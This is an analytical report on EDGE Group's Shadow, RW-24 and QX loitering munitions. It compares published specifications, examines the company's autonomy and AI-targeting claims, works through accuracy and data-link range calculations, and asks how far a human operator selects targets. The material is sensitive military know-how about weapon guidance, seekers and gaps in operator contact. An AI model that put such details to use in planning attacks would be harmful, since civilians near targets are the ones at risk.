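# EDGE Group's Shadow, RW-24 and QX loitering munitions: advertised autonomy and the role of the operator

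## What the Shadow, RW-24 and QX weapons are

The Shadow 25, Shadow 50, RW-24 and QX series are small uncrewed aircraft that EDGE Group, a defence conglomerate owned by Abu Dhabi, has sold as loitering munitions. A loitering munition is an uncrewed aircraft that can wait over an area and then destroys itself by striking a target. Journalists often call such weapons kamikaze or suicide drones, and EDGE has used "kamikaze" in its sales material. The smallest of these EDGE weapons is a 3 kg quadcopter with a payload of half a kilogram. The largest is an aeroplane of about 125 kg that can carry up to 50 kg.

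EDGE was founded in 2019 and has since bought companies and formed partnerships. Shephard's *Iran's attacks on UAE have “accelerated” Edge's plans, says company* (2026) reports that it has also set up a European division in Paris. The weapons bear the names of two EDGE subsidiaries, ADASI, which builds and supports autonomous vehicles for air, land and sea, and Halcon, which makes guided weapons.

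Sources name either Halcon or ADASI as the Shadow's maker, depending on when they were written. An undated early brochure, EDGE's *Future Technology for Defence. Now*, lists the QX drones under ADASI, and the RW-24 and both Shadows under Halcon. By February 2023, ADASI was selling the Shadow. EDGE (2023) named it as the seller when announcing a contract to supply the UAE's armed forces, and Binnie (2023), writing for the defence publisher Janes, also named it as the contractor. The two companies may have shared the work all along, since African Aerospace's *UAE's drones gives it the Edge* describes a series of loitering munitions that ADASI designed and marketed "with the manufacturer Halcon". The names "Halcon Shadow 25" and "ADASI Shadow 25" refer to the same product.

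Makers of loitering munitions often call them autonomous, which can refer to navigation, target recognition or target selection. Navigation means getting the aircraft from the launcher to the target area. In target recognition, software assigns an object seen by a sensor to a class, such as a vehicle or a radar. Target selection is the decision to attack a particular object or place, which either a person or software can make. A weapon can navigate by itself without recognising or selecting targets. For example, a soldier might enter the coordinates of a fuel depot before launch, and the aircraft would fly there by satellite navigation and dive. The flight would be automatic, but a person would have selected the target and no software would have had to recognise anything. EDGE sells both Shadows for use against fixed targets, for which coordinates may be enough. If the target is a moving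 vehicle, an operator or software also has to find it again at the end of the flight.

### The 2021 launch

EDGE presented most of these weapons on 21 February 2021, the opening day of IDEX, an arms fair in Abu Dhabi. In its press release, EDGE (2021) described the four QX drones as its first family of multirotor loitering munitions and claimed that they used artificial intelligence to strike with one-metre accuracy. The Shadow 25 and Shadow 50 formed a second range.

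EDGE added three variants of the RW-24, which was already on sale. The RW-24 Seeker has a thermal seeker, a heat-sensing device that steers the weapon in the last part of its flight. EDGE offered it for use against moving targets. The Extended Warhead and Extended Range versions raise the payload from 8 kg to 13 kg, with the extra capacity used for explosive in the first and fuel in the second.

EDGE wrote that it had designed and manufactured all of these weapons in its first year of operations. For the RW-24, that can be true only of the new variants, because Gettinger (2023), in *Database of One-Way Attack Drones*, a list published by the Vertical Flight Society, dates the original to 2019. Bozinovski reported for Janes, in *Serbia unveils loitering munition developments*, that Serbia has also presented the RW-24 as a local programme. "Manufactured" may also overstate how far along the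 Shadow and QX weapons were. In its early brochure, which must date from around the time of the launch, EDGE marked both Shadows and all four QX drones as in development and only the RW-24 as in production.

### Specifications

Nearly every published figure for these weapons comes from EDGE or its subsidiaries, and many have changed, so the table below dates each set. The main sources are EDGE's early brochure, ADASI's March 2023 product sheets *SHADOW 25* and *SHADOW 50-P*, and the product list that EDGE issued in February 2025. The table fills gaps with two Army Recognition reports from the 2021 fair, *HALCON EDGE from UAE has designed Shadow jet-engine powered UAVs loitering munitions* and *HALCON from UAE unveils RW-24 Smart Loitering Precision Attack munitions*. The speeds listed are cruising or operating speeds for the Shadows and maximum speeds for the QX drones.

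| Weapon | Airframe | Source and date | Engine | Payload | Speed | Range | Endurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow 25 | Fixed wing | EDGE, undated | Jet | 25 kg | 450 km/h | 250 km | 1 h |
| Shadow 25 | Fixed wing | ADASI, March 2023 | Jet | 25 kg | 400 km/h | 295 km | 1 h |
| Shadow 25 | Fixed wing | EDGE, February 2025 | Jet | 25 kg | 450 km/h | Not given | 1 h |
| Shadow 50 | Fixed wing | EDGE, undated | Turbojet | 50 kg | 200 km/h | 120–140 km | 40 min |
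| Shadow 50 | Fixed wing | Army Recognition, 2021 | Jet | Up to 50 kg | 200 km/h | 250 km | 4 h |
| Shadow 50-P | Fixed wing | ADASI, March 2023 | Not given | Up to 50 kg | 167 km/h | 295 km | 9 h |
| Shadow 50 | Fixed wing | EDGE, February 2025 | Petrol piston | Under 50 kg | 176 km/h | Not given | 9 h with 25 kg warhead |
| RW-24 | Fixed wing, two joined pairs | EDGE, undated | Not given | 8 kg | Over 130 km/h (cruise) | 280 km | Under 2 h |
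| RW-24 | Fixed wing, two joined pairs | Army Recognition, 2021 | Single engine, propeller | 8 kg | 130 km/h (maximum) | 100 km | Not given |
| QX-1 | Quadcopter | EDGE, February 2025 | Electric | 0.5 kg | 64 km/h | 10 km | 20 min |
| QX-2 | Quadcopter | EDGE, undated | Electric | 1.5 kg | Not given | 20 km | 30 min |
| QX-2 | Quadcopter | EDGE, February 2025 | Electric | 2.5 kg | 64 km/h | 20 km | 30 min |
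| QX-3 | Quadcopter | EDGE, undated | Electric | 6 kg | Not given | 40 km | 40 min |
| QX-3 | Quadcopter | EDGE, February 2025 | Not given | 6 kg | 64 km/h | 40 km | 40 min |

The Shadow 25 has changed least. It has always been a jet with a 25 kg payload and an hour's endurance, though its take-off weight has risen from 80 kg in the early brochure to 90 kg in March 2023 and 103 kg in February 2025. At 400 km/h it needs about 44 minutes to cover 295 km, leaving about 15 minutes to wait over the target, so in use it would be more like a small, slow cruise missile than a drone that circles for hours.

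The early brochure describes the Shadow 50 as a jet that flew at 200 km/h for 40 minutes. That gives a distance of about 133 km, in the middle of the stated range of 120 to 140 km, so the weapon would reach its maximum range with almost no fuel left for loitering. Army Recognition's report from the fair also describes a jet with the same speed, but gives it four hours' endurance and a range of 250 km. It is hard to see how both sets of figures could describe one aircraft. Two years later ADASI was selling the Shadow 50-P, which carries the same payload as the 2021 jet but is slower, weighs 125 kg at take-off instead of 85 kg, has a wingspan of 3.47 m instead of 4.05 m, and stays up for nine hours. Its endurance is longer because the jet engine has been replaced by an internal combustion engine that burns a mixture of petrol and oil, according to the February 2025 list.

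EDGE's 2025 list gives the nine-hour endurance for a 25 kg warhead, a condition that ADASI left out of its 2023 sheet. The weights in the list show that the aircraft cannot fly that long with its maximum payload of 50 kg. It weighs 43 kg empty, holds 62 kg of fuel and can weigh at most 125 kg at take-off. A 25 kg warhead therefore leaves room for 57 kg of fuel, nearly a full load, while a 50 kg warhead leaves room for 32 kg, about half. At the same rate of fuel use, 32 kg would last roughly five hours, still far more than the flight to 295 km requires.

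### The RW-24 is not a rotary-wing drone

The RW-24 is a fixed-wing aircraft. The "RW" in its name could be mistaken for "rotary wing", the usual term for helicopters and multirotors, especially since EDGE launched the new RW-24 variants on the same day as a family of quadcopters. Army Recognition describes a single fuselage with two pairs of wings that join at the ends, and one engine turning a two-blade propeller. Gettinger also classes it as fixed-wing, with a tandem layout. It weighs less than 45 kg at launch and takes off from a ramp on a single-axle trailer, so it doesn't need a runway.

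EDGE's early brochure lists the aircraft's range as 280 km, but Army Recognition and Gettinger both list 100 km. Its endurance is under two hours, so it would have to average more than 140 km/h without loitering to cover 280 km, which is therefore at best the length of a one-way flight. At 130 km/h, it would reach a target 100 km away in about 46 minutes. If its endurance is close to two hours, it could then loiter for about an hour.

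### How far the label fits the QX drones

The QX-1, QX-2 and QX-3 are multirotors that share a design with four electric propellers. The QX-1 clearly fits the definition of a loitering munition because it is a flying explosive charge. Defence Redefined reported from EDEX, a 2023 arms fair in Egypt, that the fuse can set off the charge on impact, near the target or at the operator's command.

The term "loitering munition" only partly fits the QX-2, because EDGE's early brochure offered it as a portable drone that could either deliver a guided weapon or fly into the target itself. Army Recognition's *Loitering ammunition from UAE Adasi Halcon Edge QX Shadow family drone UAV* (2021) describes it as a quadcopter able to carry one "smart bomb". The QX-3 carries up to four guided munitions and is not destroyed when it drops them, so in that role it is a small bomber. Mohamed Abdullah Al Nuaimi,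 a business development manager at the manufacturer, told Defense News in 2021 that the drone's own cameras capture the target and the information passes to a separate munition with its own optics. He put the total weight of the four munitions at 5 kg, a little under the 6 kg payload in EDGE's brochure. Gettinger's database of one-way attack drones includes the QX-1 but no other QX model, and Gettinger does not give a reason.

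Some trade press coverage is confused about what counts as a QX-3. Army Recognition's *ADASI QX-3 suicide drone is able to carry four precision-guided munitions* mentions a second, fixed-wing version that takes off vertically and flies for 90 minutes. EDGE's brochure lists those features under the QX-4, and the only QX-3 in the February 2025 list is the 40-minute version.

The QX-4 no longer belongs to this category. In 2021 it was a 20 kg electric fixed-wing aircraft that took off vertically, with a range of 40 km and an endurance of 90 minutes. According to Army Recognition's *ADASI from UAE develops QX-4 kamikaze drone* (2021), it could carry up to two guided bombs. Defense News reported at the time that the QX drones were for destroying targets, not surveillance. That November, Parakala (2021), covering the Dubai Airshow for Janes, still counted the QX-4 among the aircraft that could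 support attack missions, and contrasted it with the QX-5, a new surveillance drone based on it.

Two years later, at EDEX 2023, EDGE showed the QX-4 as a surveillance drone. Its maximum take-off weight had risen to 42 kg, and a petrol engine had replaced the electric motors for forward flight, so the motors were used only for vertical take-off and landing. EDGE still markets it as a surveillance drone in the February 2025 list, with an endurance of 13 hours and a payload of up to 7 kg. That payload would be enough for the two bombs the 2021 version carried, but EDGE no longer mentions bombs.

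### What EDGE still sells

In February 2025, EDGE listed both Shadows and the QX-1, QX-2 and QX-3 as loitering munitions, alongside a smaller Shadow 3 and a separate family called Hunter. The list puts them all under "air defence", although EDGE describes them as suited to fixed targets or ground operations, so its categories are a poor guide to what a product does.

ADASI took the Shadow 50 to the IDEF fair in Istanbul later that year. Army Recognition's *Shadow 50 Loitering Munition Expands Deep-Strike Precision Against Fixed Targets* (2025) gives the same nine-hour endurance and 167 km/h speed, but a range of 250 km instead of 295 km and a take-off weight of 135 kg instead of 125 kg. The Shadow 25 is also still on offer. Chomsky's *EDGE Group advances mobile SHADOW 25 loitering munition for rapid precision strikes*, an undated article that was online by June 2026, describes a canister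 on a truck or trailer from which a rocket booster launches the aircraft. ADASI had already listed a canister launch with a booster in March 2023, so this looks like new marketing for an existing option. The article gives a range of 250 km, as the early brochure did.

It is less clear whether the RW-24 is still on sale. It is missing from the autonomous systems and precision-guided weapons sections of the February 2025 list, where a buyer would look for it. Halcon's web page still described it as a loitering attack drone in August 2025, but this is weak evidence that it is on sale because the page may be out of date. The same page listed both Shadows as Halcon products more than two years after EDGE had begun selling them through ADASI. By December 2026, no newer sales material for the RW-24 had surfaced, nor had any announcement that EDGE had withdrawn it.

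## What EDGE says about navigation and target recognition

The QX is the only one of the three families for which EDGE has said that artificial intelligence does the targeting. EDGE made that claim when it launched the QX drones in 2021, and ADASI did not repeat it in its product sheets a year later.

### The Shadows: cameras and coordinates

ADASI's sheets for the Shadow 25 and the 50-P (*SHADOW 50*, 2023) both list GNSS, visual navigation and optical navigation under "attack guidance". GNSS, or global navigation satellite systems such as the American GPS and the Russian GLONASS, give the weapon its position. ADASI does not explain the other two or how they differ. EDGE wrote in its 2021 press release that both Shadows could fly by video navigation where GPS was unavailable, so the cameras are at least a backup for satellite signals.

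Software can navigate by camera in two main ways. It can find the aircraft's position by matching the ground below to stored aerial or satellite pictures with known coordinates, or it can track the aircraft's movement by adding up how far the ground shifts between video frames. Small errors also add up in the second method, so over a 250 km flight the aircraft would drift well off course without correction. Matching against stored pictures doesn't drift, but it needs up-to-date pictures and ground with distinctive features, which open sea and shifting dunes lack. EDGE has not said which method the Shadows use or how accurate it is.

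A camera can also help a weapon find its target at the end of the flight. In Militarnyi's *Shield AI Together With Ukrainian Iron Belly Created Attack Drone* (2025), Austin Howard of the drone maker Shield AI says that users of another weapon, the D4, upload a picture of the target with its location. The drone then flies there using beacons and visual navigation, and locks on to the target from about 5 to 10 km away, without needing GPS or a radio link. The Shadows may work similarly, with one camera entry referring to navigation on the way to the target and the other to the attack. ADASI's wording would equally fit a simpler weapon that uses the camera only to correct its position and dives at a set of coordinates.

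EDGE sells the Shadows for fixed targets, so neither design needs software that can recognise a class of objects. To hit a depot at known coordinates, the software only has to steer the aircraft until its position matches them. The aircraft will fly to whatever coordinates it is given, even if the owner has emptied the depot since the planners last looked or someone has entered the coordinates of the clinic next door by mistake. Comparing the view with a stored picture of the target would catch some of these mistakes, and is still much easier than recognising depots in general.

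Both sheets call the Shadow an "autonomous loitering UAV system", but EDGE uses the word "autonomous" loosely. Its early brochure described the flight control of the RASH-1M, a small gliding bomb, as "fully autonomous" and its current targeting as "fixed coordinates". The bomb flew itself to a place that someone else had chosen, and "autonomous" may mean no more than that for the Shadows.

Some trade coverage claims more than the company does. Army Recognition's *IDEF 2025* (2025) says the Shadow 50 tracks targets with its satellite and camera guidance and is suited to "time-sensitive targets identified in real time". ADASI's sheet makes neither claim. *IDEF 2025* lists command posts, radar systems and logistics depots as typical targets, all of which can stay in one place for hours, so "time-sensitive" may mean only that a target is urgent. Someone else could find a parked radar and pass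 on its coordinates, so the aircraft would not have to recognise it.

EDGE's product list of February 2025 gives the guidance of the smaller Shadow 3 as "GNSS / optical seeker". Neither that list nor ADASI's 2023 sheets mention a seeker for the Shadow 25 or the Shadow 50. A company selling a precision weapon has good reason to advertise a seeker, so the omission suggests that these two models lack one, though it isn't proof.

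### The RW-24 and its Seeker variant

Army Recognition reported from the 2021 fair that the basic RW-24 navigates by GPS, GLONASS and other satellite systems, and that it has "autonomous strike capabilities against various types of targets". Satellite navigation cannot distinguish between types of target, so unless the aircraft has equipment that the report doesn't mention, "various types" can only refer to what the warhead can damage.

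Coordinates are of little use against a moving vehicle. A lorry travelling at 40 km/h could cover 30 km while the RW-24 flew 100 km. Even if a spotter kept sending new positions, the lorry would move 11 m every second, and the aircraft would dive at a place the lorry had just left. The weapon therefore needs its own sensor for the last part of the flight.

EDGE advertised the RW-24 Seeker as having a "thermal automatic seeker" and said this also improved performance where GPS is unavailable. A thermal seeker can distinguish a running engine from cooler ground by day or night. EDGE did not explain the word "automatic", which leaves open the important question of whether the seeker automatically follows an object or automatically finds one.

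Before the software can follow an object, someone or something has to point it out. If an operator draws a box around a vehicle on the screen, the software stores the pattern inside the box, looks for the closest match in the next video frame, moves the box there and steers to keep it in the centre of the picture. It repeats this many times a second until impact. It doesn't need to recognise the object as a vehicle, and would follow a cow or a warm rock in the same way. It typically fails by switching to the wrong object when the vehicle passes behind a building or close to another vehicle.

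Finding an object is harder than following one because the software has no box to start from. It has to search the whole scene and determine whether anything in it belongs to the target class. It can miss a real target or accept something that only resembles one. Software that only follows an object can't make the second mistake by itself at the start, because a person has already decided what to attack.

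Other companies do advertise weapons that find their own targets. Defense Mirror's *Precision in the Skies* describes Israel Aerospace Industries' Harpy, which has a seeker that detects radar emissions. The Harpy can search a designated area, identify radars by their frequency and attack them autonomously, so nobody has to select each radar. Radars are easier to recognize than most targets because a working radar broadcasts a signal that few other objects produce.

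EDGE has made no comparable claim for the RW-24 Seeker. "Automatic" is a natural word for a device that keeps following a vehicle after an operator has marked it, but it could also describe a cruder device that steers towards the hottest object in view. The press release doesn't rule out the cruder design, which would select a target without recognising it, making it more dangerous to anyone nearby than either of the other designs.

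### The QX drones and "AI algorithms"

EDGE made its boldest claim in its 2021 press release, saying that QX drones use "sophisticated AI algorithms to target and strike" and comparing their aim to that of laser-guided munitions. "Target" is ambiguous here. It could mean that the software recognises objects, selects one to attack, or only steers towards something an operator has already selected. Army Recognition's *IDEX 2021* (2021) repeats the sentence almost word for word and adds no evidence, so it isn't independent support.

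Al Nuaimi, the business development manager, gave the fullest explanation to Defense News at the launch. He said that specialised software transfers the target from the drone's cameras to a munition with its own optics, and that the drones can "identify targets" through their cameras.

Al Nuaimi's account mostly describes a handover from the drone to the munition. The munition has to find, in its own camera view, the object that the drone's camera saw from a slightly different angle. Software can do that by comparing images, without classifying the object. Al Nuaimi did not specify whether a person or the software first picks out the object. The word "identify" could describe either, because an operator watching a video feed can also be said to identify targets through a camera. The account also doesn't fit the QX-1, which carries no separate munition.

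Defense News added that facial recognition would make a loitering munition stand out, but that the QX drones don't have it. Their software might still be able to recognise vehicles, or people in general, which is a more likely use for a weapon sold to infantry than finding a particular person.

The AI claim was plausible for its time. In the same article, Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a think tank, said that both states and armed groups could already obtain short-range quadcopter munitions with increasingly advanced algorithms. But he thought few countries had the technology for a fast, long-range munition that could make its own attack decisions. He was speaking about loitering munitions in general, so neither remark is evidence of what EDGE had built.

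The product sheets of October 2022 claim much less. ADASI's *QX-1 Loitering Munitions* (2022) lists the drone's guidance as "GNSS, with option for TV/Thermal Camera tracker (seeker)". ADASI's *QX-2 Loitering Munitions* (2022) and *QX-3 Loitering Munition* (2022) contain the same line, and none of the three sheets mentions AI. The tracker, a device that follows an object, is optional. Without it, a QX-1 still sends video to its operator, but its only listed guidance is satellite navigation. Any AI that guides the weapon by camera would therefore be part of the option, although EDGE had claimed AI for the whole family.

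The two accounts can be reconciled. Many modern trackers use machine learning, so EDGE's publicists may have described an ordinary tracker as AI, and ADASI's sheet may then have left out the label. EDGE may also have announced a feature it had not finished, since its early brochure marked all four QX drones as in development. That brochure's QX entries don't mention AI either. The first explanation is simpler, but EDGE has published nothing to confirm it.

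### What an accuracy of 1 m means

EDGE gave the QX drones' accuracy as a circular error probable (CEP) of 1 m. CEP is the radius around the aim point within which half of the weapons land, so the other half land further away.

A CEP also allows an estimate of how far away the others land, provided that the errors are centred on the aim point and follow a normal distribution with the same spread, σ, in every direction. The share of weapons that land further than a distance R from the aim point is then exp(−R²/2σ²). By definition this share is one half when R equals the CEP, which fixes σ and gives a simpler formula:

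Share landing within R = 1 − 2^(−(R/CEP)²)

With a CEP of 1 m, about 94% of rounds should land within 2 m (1 − 2^(−4)). For comparison, EDGE's February 2025 list gives the Desert Sting 16, a small glide bomb, a CEP of 10 m with satellite and inertial guidance and 3 m with an added laser seeker. Valpolini reports the same two figures in *Inside EDGE*. The table applies the formula to all three CEPs.

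| Distance from aim point | CEP of 1 m (QX claim) | CEP of 3 m (Desert Sting 16 with laser) | CEP of 10 m (Desert Sting 16 without laser) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 m | 50% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Within 2 m | 94% | 27% | 3% |
| Within 5 m | Nearly 100% | 85% | 16% |
| Within 10 m | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 50% |

If the QX figure is right, the drones are considerably more accurate than this laser-guided bomb. That is believable for a slow quadcopter, which can correct its course until the last moment, while a bomb released from high altitude has less room to do so. It is harder to believe for a QX drone that steers by ordinary satellite navigation, which typically has errors of several metres. The figure therefore most likely applies to drones with the optional camera tracker, but EDGE did not say so. The difference would matter most for the QX-1, whose half-kilogram payload leaves little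 margin for a miss.

ADASI has been similarly vague about the RASH-2H, another glide bomb. The bomb uses GPS and inertial guidance, with an optional camera through which someone can place a cursor on the target. A representative gave Janes a CEP of 1 m, but Janes's report doesn't specify whether that figure depends on the camera.

A CEP of 1 m, even if accurate, would not show that the weapon had aimed at the right object. If the tracker locks on to a farmer's pickup instead of a military one, 94% of weapons with that CEP will land within 2 m of the farmer's pickup. Wrong coordinates have the same effect. EDGE acknowledges this for Al Tariq, its guidance kit for aircraft bombs, by giving accuracy figures "excluding Target Location Errors" in the February 2025 list, but it attached no such note to the QX claim.

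### AI claims since the launch

In 2021, EDGE presented the QX drones as UAE-made weapons with sophisticated AI. At the IDEX fair in 2023, it announced a contract worth 1.1 billion dirhams to supply Hunter loitering munitions to the UAE's armed forces, and wrote that the deal included "the first UAE-made defence solution to integrate advanced AI". Both statements can be true only if "advanced" means something different from "sophisticated", or if the QX drones had not become a finished product. The Hunter 2-S also used AI for a different purpose, to coordinate several aircraft in a swarm.

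In its February 2025 list, EDGE claims no AI features for the Shadow 25, Shadow 50, QX-1, QX-2 or QX-3. The entries are short, so the omission alone would mean little, but elsewhere in the list EDGE advertises "AI-driven navigation" for HAVOC, a robotic combat vehicle, and facial recognition for a body camera. EDGE's *QX-3*, an undated web page, also does not mention AI, and presents the drone, which has onboard video, as a tool for operators.

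Later that year, FlightGlobal's *Disruptive solutions for a changing world* (2025), a supplement produced in partnership with EDGE, did not repeat the claim. The supplement mentions AI often, and Chaouki Kasmi, EDGE's president of technologies and industrialisation, says it is "everywhere" in the development of electronic warfare, radars and sensors. But the supplement credits the Shadow 50 only with "advanced guidance features and onboard video navigation".

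The supplement also describes XRANGE, EDGE's test range on an island near Abu Dhabi. It has a mock village of 350 shipping containers where developers can train the AI of autonomous aircraft to recognise urban structures and patterns. FlightGlobal doesn't name the aircraft, and it mentions parcel delivery as one possible use. This is evidence that EDGE has facilities for such work, but it doesn't show that any Shadow or QX drone has benefited from them.

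The latest marketing for the Shadow 25 also repeats the older description of autonomous operation, video navigation and fixed targets. Chomsky reported this marketing by June 2026 in an article mainly about launching the munition from a canister.

### What the documents leave out

None of the sales material for the three families names a class of object that the software can recognise. A buyer can't tell from it whether a QX drone distinguishes a tank from a lorry, or a person from a dog.

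EDGE has not published any error rates for recognition either, and these would matter more than the CEP if the software did choose targets. To take invented figures, a program might detect 95% of military lorries and wrongly flag 2% of civilian ones. On a road with 5 military and 200 civilian lorries, it would flag about 5 military and 4 civilian lorries, so almost half of its proposed targets would be civilian. Someone judging the system would need both error rates and some idea of the mix of traffic.

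EDGE also did not say how many drones it had flown to test the 1 m claim, from what distance, in what wind and light, or whether the targets were moving. A figure from trials against a stationary panel on a calm morning might not hold for a vehicle in dust. ADASI advertises "high-precision strike" for the Shadows without giving a number.

The public material also doesn't cover what the weapon does if its seeker loses the target seconds before impact, which smoke, darkness or an intervening building could cause. The weapon might climb away and wait, continue to the target's last known position, or lock on to the nearest similar shape. EDGE may explain this to buyers in private. Army Recognition mentions that the RW-24 has "multiple abort options" but doesn't explain whether the software can use them or only the operator.

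## What is said about the human operator

EDGE tells buyers of its Hunter 2-S and Hunter 10 loitering munitions that a person designates the target and activates the attack. It does not say this in its sales material for the Shadow 25, Shadow 50, RW-24 and QX drones. Descriptions of those weapons mention operators, control stations and video, but these features do not establish that a person chooses the target.

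The table lists the operator's tasks at each stage, according to sales material and press reports. "Not stated" means that these sources don't cover the point.

| Weapon | Before launch | In flight | At the moment of attack | Who selects the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RW-24 | Sets up the launcher | One operator watches a thermal image or a map | "Multiple abort options", user not stated | Not stated |
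| QX-1 | Carries it in a backpack | Watches video | Can set off the charge by command | Not stated |
| QX-2 | Not stated | Has a video and control link, task not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| QX-3 | Brings it by light vehicle | One operator sets the flight path and watches video | "Manages payloads" | Not stated |
| Shadow 25 | Transports and fires it | Has a data link to 100 km, task not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
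| Shadow 50 | Not stated | Has a data link to 100 km, task not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Hunter 2-S and Hunter 10 | Not stated | The aircraft flies and searches by itself | Remote pilot activates the attack | Remote pilot |

### Five levels of control

Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, an academic report on automation in these weapons, distinguish five levels of human control:

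1. A person considers a specific target before starting the attack, often by looking at it.
2. A person picks from a list of targets that software has generated.
3. A person approves an attack on a target that software has identified.
4. Software selects the target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. Software selects the target and attacks without any direct human involvement.

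The level alone doesn't show how good the control is. Bode and Watts warn that a soldier under stress may approve whatever the software suggests, or may know too little about the surroundings to judge it. They also treat limits on target types, area and flight time as forms of control. If a weapon searches a larger area for longer, the person who launched it is less able to foresee what it will hit.

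### The RW-24 operator can abort, but may not have chosen

Army Recognition gives the fullest account of the RW-24's controls. One operator uses a portable control station and a radar, and can switch between a thermal image of the battlefield and a map showing the positions of the target and the aircraft. The article doesn't explain what the radar is for. It says the weapon has both "multiple abort options" and "autonomous strike capabilities".

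These two claims can both be true of at least two very different weapons. In one, the operator selects the target by entering the coordinates of a bunker, and the aircraft flies there and dives by itself unless the operator calls it off. In the other, the operator sends the aircraft to an area where the seeker's software selects a warm object as the target, and the aircraft dives on it unless the operator calls it off. The operator might have the same screen and abort button in both cases, but in the second has only a veto over the software's choice of target.

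The map is weak evidence for the first reading. It can show the target's position only if the system already has it, and the simplest way for the system to get it is for someone to enter it. But a seeker could also supply the position during the flight.

How useful the abort options are depends on what the operator can see and how quickly they can react. At 130 km/h the aircraft covers 36 m every second, so an operator who notices a bus when the weapon is 500 m from impact has about 14 seconds to understand the picture, decide and send the command. An operator using the map would see the two positions but might not see the bus. The thermal image would show a warm vehicle, but perhaps not whether it was an ambulance. An abort command also needs a working data link, and Army Recognition doesn't give the range of the RW-24's link.

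### The QX drones send video to an operator

The sales material for the QX drones contains more about the operator than the material for the other two families. ADASI's 2022 sheet for the QX-1 advertises an onboard video feed for operators and lists a link for video and control data. Army Recognition (2021) reports that the system includes a ground control unit.

Only one of the QX-1's fuse settings, operator command, requires a person to trigger the explosion, for example above a trench. With the impact or proximity setting, the drone could explode without further human action once it had begun its attack. The command setting might also let an operator destroy the drone harmlessly in the air, but ADASI doesn't advertise that use. Army Recognition mentions that attacks can be aborted, but as a general advantage of loitering munitions, not as a feature of the QX-1.

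ADASI doesn't give the range of the QX data links. At its top speed of 64 km/h, the QX-1 could fly about 21 km in its 20 minutes of endurance, but its listed range is 10 km. The data link may set that limit, in which case the operator would be in contact with the munition for the whole flight. The figure may also allow for time waiting over the target, or for the battery draining faster at full speed.

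ADASI offers an extra surveillance camera for the QX-2 to gather information before and after an attack. Someone could use it to examine a target first. The camera could record the aftermath only if the drone drops a weapon and survives, because a QX-2 that flies into its target destroys the camera. Seeing what it had hit would then require another drone or an observer.

ADASI claims that the QX-3 "empowers operators to respond to changing realities in real time". EDGE repeats the line on its website, and the February 2025 product list closely paraphrases it. According to Army Recognition, a single operator can set the drone's flight path and manage its payloads in flight. Managing payloads probably includes releasing the bombs, although it could refer to the camera.

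This is the best evidence of human involvement for any of the three families. An operator who can respond in real time must have a working link and some ability to change the mission. The wording would still fit a drone whose software proposed targets for the operator to approve or reject. ADASI may have thought it obvious that the operator chooses the targets, as would be normal for a small quadcopter with a video feed, but it didn't say so.

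### The Shadows can fly far beyond their data link

ADASI's March 2023 sheets for the Shadow 25 and the Shadow 50-P do not mention an operator. Each lists a maximum range of 295 km and a data link range of 100 km. If the control station is at the launch site and the link is direct, the aircraft can therefore fly up to 195 km without contact. The time this takes is

Time without contact = (range − data link range) / cruising speed

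The table also gives results for the 250 km range in Chomsky's article on the Shadow 25 and Army Recognition's 2025 report on the Shadow 50.

| Weapon | Cruising speed | Range | Distance beyond the link | Time beyond the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow 25 | 400 km/h | 295 km | 195 km | 29 minutes |
| Shadow 25 | 400 km/h | 250 km | 150 km | 23 minutes |
| Shadow 50 | 167 km/h | 295 km | 195 km | 70 minutes |
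| Shadow 50 | 167 km/h | 250 km | 150 km | 54 minutes |

EDGE's 2025 list gives the same 100 km link range but slightly higher speeds, which shorten the two longest gaps to about 26 minutes for the Shadow 25 and 66 minutes for the Shadow 50.

These times assume that the aircraft flies straight to its target. A Shadow 25 that loitered beyond the link's range until its fuel ran out could be out of contact for 45 minutes. A Shadow 50 loitering in the same way could be out of contact for more than eight hours, since it has a nine-hour endurance and needs only about 36 minutes to fly the first 100 km. Army Recognition's statement that the 100 km link ensures "a stable connection with the operator during the mission" can't be true of a mission to 250 km unless something extends the link.

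The user could relay the signal through a second aircraft or put a control station nearer the target. A station 195 km ahead of the launcher would be in contact for the last 200 km of a 295 km flight, including the attack, but its crew would have to work within 100 km of the target. A satellite link would avoid that problem, and EDGE's 2025 list includes one for several larger drones. The Reach-S, for example, has a 200 km direct link, with satellite communication as an option. EDGE mentions no such option for either Shadow.

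Contact could also fail within 100 km. A direct radio link needs a roughly clear line between the antenna and the aircraft, and the Earth's curvature blocks that line at long distances. Over flat ground, an antenna on a 10 m mast would lose an aircraft 100 km away once it descended below about 450 m. The operator could therefore lose any video feed during the final dive, when an abort might be needed. ADASI hasn't specified whether the link carries video to the operator, and the Shadow's "onboard video navigation" could work entirely inside the aircraft.

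The weapon doesn't necessarily select its own target when it loses contact, since a person may have entered the coordinates of a building before launch. But that person could no longer respond to changes. If a family took shelter in the building after the Shadow 50 had passed the 100 km mark, nobody at the launch site could call off the attack.

An attack on known coordinates is also the technically simpler explanation. The researcher Jean-Marc Rickli told Defense News in 2021 that a weapon's complexity depends on its role, speed and level of autonomy. He thought few countries could combine high speed and long range with autonomous attack decisions. The Shadow 25 is fast and has a long range, but it would not need to make such decisions if its target were fixed. Rickli's remarks don't cover anything EDGE has added since 2021.

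### The Hunters have a remote pilot

According to EDGE Group's web page for the Hunter 2-S, the aircraft flies to an area by itself and loiters while searching. Once a target has been identified, "a remote pilot designates the target and activates engagement" through what EDGE calls man-in-the-loop control. The weapon's strike range and communication range are both 50 km, so the pilot can stay in contact throughout. EDGE Group's *HUNTER 10* page uses the same wording for a larger weapon with a range of 100 km.

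Even with this wording, EDGE doesn't specify who identifies the target. The pilot might spot a vehicle in the video and mark it, or might confirm one that the software has already marked. The phrase "in the loop" doesn't make this clear, because even specialists use it loosely. Bode and Watts class approving a target identified by software as "on the loop" in their list of five levels, but in their summary they describe operators who authorise such strikes as "in the loop".

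EDGE advertises a remote pilot for some of its weapons, but the lack of such wording for the others is only weak evidence that they have none. The 2025 product list includes the man-in-the-loop wording for the Hunter 2-S and Hunter 10 but omits it for the Hunter 5 and the Hunter SP, a small drone that a soldier can carry. It is more likely that different people wrote the entries than that EDGE removed the pilot from those two models alone.

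EDGE Group's *SHADOW* page advertises "precision autonomous target acquisition and engagement" for the Shadow 3, a small drone with an optical seeker. This suggests that software can find a target and attack it. The Shadow 3 is also meant to intercept other drones, which may leave a person little time to react. EDGE doesn't make the claim of autonomy for the Shadow 25 or Shadow 50, and the shared name is no reason to assume it applies to them.

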